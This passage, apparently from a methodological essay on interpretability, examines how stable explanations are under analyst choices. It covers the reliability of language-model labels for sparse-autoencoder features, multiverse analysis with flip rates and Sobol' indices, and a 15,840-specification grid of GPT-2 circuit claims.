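A second threshold sets the minimum score a name needs to be reported. In the study of chairs and horses, neuron 257 was named "tent" with a score of 0.042, just above the cut-off of 0.04. If the cut-off had been 0.05, about half of the 69 neurons in the supplement's list would have lost at least one of their two names. Fewer neurons would have seemed to change meaning, and more would have had no name.

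### Automatic feature labelling

Researchers now often leave the naming to language models, as in the study of sparse autoencoders by van der Ben and colleagues. They took their features from two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. The language model that describes a feature, called the explainer, reads up to ten texts that activate it. The one that scores the description, called the scorer, helps to test it in four ways:

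- Simulation: the scorer predicts the feature's activations from the description. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- Detection: the scorer picks out the texts that activate the feature, and 0.5 is the result expected by chance.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether somebody has marked the right words within a text.
- Purity: the scorer rates how well each text fits the description, and the score is high if the texts with the highest activations fit it best.

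The researchers varied the corpus (the text collection), the random draw of activating texts, the explainer, and the wording of the description, which they changed with paraphrases. To measure whether features kept their scores, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

The first variance measures lasting differences between features, and the second measures how much a single feature's score varies across conditions. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score. A value near 0 means a feature's score under one condition does not help predict its score under another, and the estimate can fall slightly below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values of at least 0.75 as good and values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell below gives the Pythia result first and the Apertus result second.

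| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference except in fuzzing, but sampling new texts from the same corpus gave poor results for every score on both models.

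A feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text, so a low value for the corpus does not necessarily mean error. One Apertus feature received the description "titles and headings" on a mixed web collection, "passive voice" on Wikipedia and "assembly language" (a kind of computer code) on a collection of programs. Each description predicted the activations moderately well on its own corpus, with simulation scores from 0.48 to 0.68, so a test on that corpus alone would not have revealed the conflict. The descriptions of a Pythia feature varied less, mentioning bacteria, diseases and computer viruses, which all fit a broader idea of infection. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between two general web collections, where specialised features are a less likely explanation.

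### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Across the five draws on Pythia, the top-ranked features changed but the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629, because the noise in individual features' scores largely cancels out in the average. The reported figures imply that one feature's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.05, while lasting differences between features had a standard deviation of only about 0.02. The ten highest-scoring features were therefore mostly those that scored high by chance, and others ranked highest in a new draw.

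Averages are not always stable, though. For simulation on Pythia, the average ranged from −0.124 to 0.522 across draws, and for purity from 0.302 to 0.623.

On Pythia, descriptions from different draws were even more alike than those from different explainers (average cosine similarity of 0.892 versus 0.853), but the simulation scores were far less reliable across draws. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. The researchers attribute this variation to the texts used to test the description.

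This failure differs from the one with neuron 221. A new draw usually changed how well supported a feature's apparent meaning seemed, but not the meaning itself, whereas a new corpus could change the description. In a chain that keeps only the best-scoring features, the draw would still affect the final claim by determining which features remain.

### What the correlations leave out

The intraclass correlation can exaggerate a problem because it falls when features differ little, even if the noise stays the same. For detection on Pythia, the noise was about 0.05 with both new draws and paraphrases. The correlation was 0.18 with new draws and 0.82 with paraphrases, mainly because the features in the paraphrase experiment differed more, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. This does not explain the simulation scores, where the noise itself rose from about 0.12 with paraphrases to more than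 0.3 with new draws.

The study used only Gemini Flash as the scorer, so it does not measure variation between scorers. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases in the main experiment, which could make the scores look more robust to wording than they are. A small test on Pythia with paraphrases from GPT-4o mini gave similar correlations for simulation and detection but a lower one for purity (0.46, compared with 0.65). The study used only one layer of each model and two explainers, both fairly small models. Van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other scorers, layers or kinds of autoencoder.

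They propose a stability check for researchers who want to use such scores. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times and changes only one factor, by default the draw of texts. The check has two minimum requirements:

- an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5
- an overlap between the top-ranked features of at least twice what chance would produce

None of the four scores meets the first requirement on either model when new samples are drawn. Meeting both requirements would show only that a score is repeatable, since a wrong description can get the same score every time.

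A short reporting list accompanies the check:

- the corpus, with its name, size and type of text
- the number of activating texts and how the researcher selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list omits the scorer and the layer, which the study did not vary, although both could affect the scores. It also omits the rule for choosing which features to evaluate. On Apertus, 264 features had at least one activating text in one of the four collections, but only 130 had ten. A researcher who required ten would leave out about half of them, and readers could not tell this from the average score.

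## Whether the final conclusion survives when every stage is varied

An unstable layer or feature name matters to the person receiving an explanation only if it changes the final claim. A later stage may cancel the change, as in the loan example, where the same two features pass the 15% threshold with either baseline. Otherwise, the person may be given a different reason. An analyst can find out which happens by running a multiverse analysis of the whole chain.

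### Building a multiverse

In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe four steps: list the decisions that could vary, find legitimate alternatives for each, drop the combinations that make no sense, and run the rest. They applied these steps to an earlier finding that news outlets write more about China when their country trades more with it. Six decisions, such as how often an article must mention China to count, gave 144 combinations. The estimated effect was positive in every combination, but in some the interval of plausible values included zero, so confidence in the effect's direction depended on the settings.

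For an explanation chain, the list should give a source for each setting, such as a published method or a library default. This makes it harder for an analyst to pad the list with convenient options or leave out awkward ones. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, suggests asking whether a reviewer would accept each complete specification as the only analysis in a paper. The test applies to whole specifications because two settings that are reasonable on their own may not work together.

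They also distinguish defensible specifications from equivalent ones, since two accepted ways to score a psychological task may measure different things. An analyst who thinks two baselines correspond to different questions should likewise run a separate multiverse analysis for each.

Next, the analyst fixes the rule that turns the chain's output into a final claim. If a person worded every claim by hand, nobody could separate the effect of the settings from that of the wording. In the loan example, the rule could turn case A into the reason "income" and case B into "time in the job". With a less detailed rule that turned both into "the applicant's circumstances", the claims would agree perfectly, but the applicant would learn nothing from them.

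Once all N specifications have run, and n_c of them have given claim c, the flip rate F and the modal share π are

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)] and π = (largest n_c) / N

In the loan example, four specifications support each of the two conclusions, so the flip rate is F = 1 − (12 + 12)/56, or 57%, and π is 50%. In a large multiverse where 95% of specifications agree, F is about 10%.

A specification curve shows the same results in more detail. The analyst plots every result in order of size and marks the settings behind each one in a grid underneath. With only two possible claims, the curve has a single step, but the grid shows that of the four specifications that retrieve A, three use the zero baseline, three use raw distance, and the thresholds split evenly. Short and colleagues warn that these plots become hard to read with thousands of specifications.

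The modal share depends on which specifications are included, so it should not be read as the probability that a claim is correct. Suppose the bank adds a third distance measure, the sum of the raw differences. Here it always retrieves the same case as the existing raw distance, so A now wins by seven specifications to five. A's share has risen from 50% to 58%, although nobody has learned anything about the model or the applicant. Short and colleagues point out more generally that a result's frequency in a multiverse does not indicate how likely it is to be true. Jessica Hullman, in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, adds that people who disagree about the right analysis will probably also disagree about which analyses belong in the multiverse.

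### Finding the choices that matter

If the claim changes too often, the analyst will want to know which choices cause the changes. Changing one setting at a time can give different answers depending on the starting settings, as the loan example shows.

| Starting specification | Claim | Single changes that alter the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline, 50%, raw | A | Baseline |
| Zero baseline, 50%, scaled | A | Baseline, threshold |
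| Zero baseline, 15%, raw | A | Scaling |
| Zero baseline, 15%, scaled | B | Threshold, scaling |
| Average applicant, 50%, raw | B | Baseline, threshold |
| Average applicant, 50%, scaled | B | Baseline |
| Average applicant, 15%, raw | A | Threshold, scaling |
| Average applicant, 15%, scaled | B | Scaling |

An analyst who started from the first row would blame the baseline and recommend standardising it, while one who started from the third would call the baseline harmless and blame the scaling. Both would have tested all three choices and reported the results correctly.

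Variance shares use all eight specifications at once. Let the result f be 0 for case A and 1 for case B. The first-order share of a choice is the part of the variance that comes from that choice acting alone, and the total share also includes its interactions with other choices:

first-order share of i = Var(average of f for each option of i) / Var(f)

total share of i = average of Var(f when only i changes) / Var(f)

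With four zeros and four ones, the variance of f is 0.25. The average of f is 0.25 with the zero baseline and 0.75 with the average applicant as the baseline. These two averages have a variance of 0.0625, so the baseline's first-order share is 0.0625/0.25, or 0.25. For the total share, the analyst fixes the threshold and the scaling and switches only the baseline. This changes the claim in two of the four combinations of threshold and scaling, which gives variances of 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.125, so the total share is 0.125/0.25, or 0.5.

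| Choice | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scaling | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first-order shares add up to only half the variance. The other half comes from the threshold's interactions with the baseline (0.25) and the scaling (0.25). The total shares add up to 1.5 because each interaction is counted once for each of its two choices. The threshold looks irrelevant if judged by its first-order share alone, although its total share is as large as that of either of the other two choices.

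Statisticians call these shares Sobol' indices. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses them within a single stage, to score the regions of an image. Hiding only one eye or only the mouth may barely affect how a network classifies a face, while hiding both may change the result a lot. A method that hides one region at a time would miss this joint effect.

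*Pinpointing Pivot Points* introduces DECIDE, a method that generalises the two shares. The analyst groups specifications that differ only in the choice of interest, measures the spread of results within each group, then summarises the spreads. If the analyst measures spread by variance, takes the mean across groups, and divides by the overall variance, DECIDE gives the Sobol' indices. When a chain has more than two possible claims, they have no natural coding as 0 and 1, so the analyst could measure spread by the flip rate within each group instead.

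*Pinpointing Pivot Points* also tests how far the usual regression can mislead when choices interact. In an artificial multiverse with three decisions, switching either of the first two always moved the result by five percentage points, and switching the third moved it by four. But the regression gave the first two an importance of zero, and a random forest with default settings also ranked the third decision as the most important.

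The same thing happened in a multiverse of 1,728 real analyses of a claim that hurricanes with female names are deadlier. The decision whether to take the logarithm of the damage figures ranked third of seven by total effect, but only 0.1% of that effect came from the decision acting alone, and it ranked last in the regression. The regression also fitted the results poorly, with an adjusted R² of 0.49.

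The researchers also fixed one decision at a time and checked whether the ranking of the others held. For the hurricanes, the average rank correlation was 0.86 for DECIDE's total effects, 0.85 for a fitted model that counted interactions, and 0.69 for the regression. Most of the improvement in stability over the regression therefore seems to come from counting interactions, which an analyst can do in several ways.

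A decision with a small average effect can still have a serious effect in rare cases. In another artificial example with 4,096 specifications, one decision made no difference unless six others all had particular settings, and then it cut accuracy by 30 percentage points. It ranked last of twelve by average effect and first by largest effect. When the final claim is either A or B, the largest effect only shows whether a choice ever changes the claim, and all three choices in the loan example do.

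### A grid of 15,840 specifications

In August 2026, a researcher reported a pre-registered multiverse of this kind for circuits in GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". The researcher varied seven analyst choices, including the evaluation metric and the random seed, and took every setting from a published implementation. A fixed program then described features of each circuit, such as its size and the layers it used, in a structured statement of the kind a provider might file under the EU AI Act.

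The researcher ran 15,840 specifications, and 7,561 produced a claim. Among those 7,561, the most common claim appeared in only 41.1%, and two specifications drawn at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common claims, one placed the mechanism in early layers and the other in late layers.

The evaluation metric had the largest effect on the claim, but fixing it still left a flip rate of 59.4%. A different choice had the largest effect on circuit size, so an analyst who looked only at size would have standardised a setting that had less effect on the claim.

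The researcher proposes a rule for deciding when such a claim is fit to file. The provider lists the defensible settings with a citation for each, publishes the program that turns results into claims, runs the grid and reports the flip rate and the modal share. The claim is acceptable at tolerance α if

π ≥ 1 − α

If a regulator tolerates disagreement from 5% of specifications, at least 95% must agree. The GPT-2 claim would pass only if the regulator tolerated disagreement from at least 58.9% of them.

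The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't need to decide which settings are right. The regulator does need to check the list, because a duplicate distance measure like the one in the loan example would also raise the modal share in a filing. The rule also encourages vague claims, because a provider could meet any tolerance by reporting only that the model uses some of its layers.

All of this evidence comes from one model and one task. The researcher has pre-registered a smaller grid of 924 combinations on Pythia-160m, a language model of a different design, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The paper describes the flip rate as a lower bound because the software lacked at least one defensible way of switching off parts of the network. This doesn't follow, since extra specifications could agree with the most common claim and lower the flip rate.

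### Circuit size and discarded specifications

Much of the 73.2% comes from differences in the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges (connections between parts of the network). Size is part of the claim, so claims from circuits in different size classes automatically disagree. The table compares circuits of equal size with each other and with random circuits that the same program turned into claims.

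| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 79% of all pairs compare circuits of different sizes, and roughly 85% of those pairs disagree. Pairs of equal-sized circuits disagree only about 27% of the time, compared with about 42% for random circuits weighted in the same way. The discovery methods' results are therefore more consistent than chance, at least among small circuits.

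The 27% figure averages two very different groups. All circuits with 5,000 edges lead to the same claim, as do all circuits with 10,000. Among circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer, pairs of equal size lead to different claims 45% of the time, and most of those pairs compare circuits with only ten edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits lead to different claims more often than random ones do, probably because a large random sample of edges spreads evenly over the network and nearly always fits the same description.

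Another problem is that the grid lost 52.3% of its specifications. The losses were uneven across evaluation metrics, so the surviving results give some metrics more weight than others. One of the seven documented discovery objectives did not run on the software's own standard task. Linde and colleagues argue that a multiverse should report such failures, because researchers usually switch settings without reporting it until the software works.

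Even if every discarded specification had given the most common claim, the modal share would have been about 72%, so the claim would still fail at any tolerance below 28%. The missing results do make the exact figures of 73.2% and 41.1% uncertain.

### Whether to remove unfaithful results first

A circuit that cannot do the task is poor evidence of how the model does it. In the GPT-2 experiment, average accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits, close to chance for a choice between two names, to 95% for the largest. A third of the claims came from circuits with ten edges, and counting them alongside claims from accurate circuits makes the combined result less informative about the model.

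Short and colleagues allow an analyst to set a minimum standard and drop any specification that falls below it. This seems right for an explanation chain if the analyst fixes the standard in advance. In the GPT-2 grid, a strict standard would remove the ten-edge circuits and keep the largest, which agree completely at any given size. But random circuits of those sizes also all give one claim. The agreement may therefore come from a description so broad that almost any large circuit fits it, in which case it would be weak evidence that the claim is correct. An acceptance rule should require a claim to beat random circuits as well as reach a given modal share.

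The standard for judging an explanation is also an analyst choice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the network. Similarly, Picard and colleagues found that the deletion test ranks attribution methods differently depending on what replaces the missing pixels.

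*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to test a circuit. The strict test keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected, while the lenient test also keeps every other edge leaving the same components. Switching to the lenient test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit could easily pass a filter based on the lenient test and fail one based on the strict test.

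Even a good filter may leave more than one answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that penalises overlap with circuits already found. For a single task, it finds several circuits with different structures that are all faithful, sparse and complete. An analyst should therefore report the flip rate before and after filtering, and repeat the filtering with more than one test. If the flip rate falls sharply under every test, poor specifications caused most of the disagreement. If it falls under only one, the claim also depends on which test the analyst chose.

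### Many circuits, one mechanism

Another objection is that different circuits may describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in which a language model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and must answer D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five models of different sizes using ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output.

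The circuits looked different for common and rare words. But edges found only with rare words helped with all words, whereas they should have helped mainly with rare words if the differences reflected separate mechanisms. A core of edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal signals between runs with common and rare words also did not disrupt the computation.

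To check that these tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of the networks used different components for each rule, then ran the same analysis, which correctly found different mechanisms. For the copying task, the transfer test could reliably detect an accuracy advantage as small as about one to three percentage points, depending on the model, so it might have missed a smaller one.

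The author of the GPT-2 experiment replies that circuits with one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits agreed on whether they got an example right 60.3% of the time, but circuits with the same accuracies would agree on about 59.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives about 0.015, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The circuits also shared few edges, with a median overlap of 4%.

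The reply is weaker than the low kappa suggests. Circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero with any other circuit, and the grid contains many of them. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including the largest, where circuits were right about 95% of the time. But for circuits that accurate, kappa depends mostly on the few examples they get wrong. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism, each missing different edges, could err on different examples and also have a kappa near zero. The result shows that the circuits don't behave identically on every example, but they could still share a mechanism. Moving edges from one circuit to another, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, would be a better test.

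The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input words and kept one discovery method, while the GPT-2 grid changed the analyst's settings. Discovery methods can differ greatly in quality. For models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from a common gradient-based method recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. So the circuits that work well could share a mechanism even if a grid that also includes poor circuits shows little agreement.

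Even if the objection is correct, the conflicting statements remain a problem for the reader. If the same mechanism lies behind both a circuit in early layers and a circuit in late layers, neither statement fully describes where the mechanism is. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) concludes that a claim about a circuit should specify which part of the network the researcher reported, the pruning threshold, and the level at which they compared circuits.

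### The missing test for single predictions

No published study appears to have varied the baseline, layer, relevance metric and threshold together to explain one prediction. The GPT-2 grid covers a whole analysis, but its claims are about a task rather than a single prediction. Hwang and colleagues varied the random parts of SHAP, which is a single stage, and Bensmail varied the model's training.

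The closest study is *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), which works with individual prompts. It computes the attribution scores once, prunes them under several configurations, and keeps only the edges that survive in all of them. The resulting circuit is 28 times smaller than all the versions combined but retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence. Because every version starts from the same scores, a poor choice at the attribution stage would affect them all. Keeping only what all versions share can also leave nothing. In the loan example, one specification keeps only income and another only years in the job, so no feature appears in every list and the bank would have no reason to give.

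A full test is feasible with the image chain that Bacha and George used, which retrieves influential training images and then highlights pixels inside them. Suppose a small image network has learned from 50,000 pictures. A modest grid could look like this:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance metric and layer | Euclidean distance or cosine at each of four layers, gradient cosine, relative influence | 10 |
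| Training images kept | 3, 10 or 20 | 3 |
| Baseline for pixel scores | Black, average image or blurred image | 3 |
| Threshold | Top 5%, 10% or 20% of pixels | 3 |

This gives 270 specifications. The choice of layer applies to only 216 of them, because the two gradient-based metrics do not need a layer. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* recommends computing the importance of such a choice only over the specifications where it applies, and reporting how much of the multiverse those specifications cover.

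A fixed rule should produce the final claim here too. If people have already marked the animal, the background and any added object in each picture, a program can select the region that contains most of the highlighted pixels. Some networks should have a planted shortcut, such as a red square on every sheep, so the right answer is known. The researcher should also run the grid on a network with random parameters. If the claims about that network agree as often as those about the trained network, the agreement comes from the pictures or from the rule.

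Researchers can reuse most of the computation across specifications. They process the training images once and store their embeddings and gradients. For each prediction, ten rankings of up to 20 images with three baselines need at most 600 pixel maps. With integrated gradients at Captum's default of 50 steps, that means 30,000 gradient calculations. Changing the threshold or the number of images kept then takes almost no extra computation. A hundred predictions would take three million gradient calculations, about as many as 60 passes through the training data. The gradient-based metrics would add to this because they need second derivatives, and relative influence also needs an approximation to the Hessian.

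Circuit discovery takes far more computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for 75 circuits, or nearly ten hours each. When a full grid would take too much computation, Linde and colleagues suggest preregistering a "mini-multiverse" of the most important choices. An analyst can also estimate the headline figures from a random sample. A hundred specifications drawn from a very large grid would be enough to estimate the modal share to within about ten percentage points, but measuring interactions reliably would require more.

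The study should report the flip rate for each prediction as well as the average. An average of 25% could mean that every explanation is somewhat unstable, or that half the predictions always receive the same reason while each of the others receives two reasons equally often. In the second case, an analyst could give a single reason for the stable half and would know which predictions needed both.
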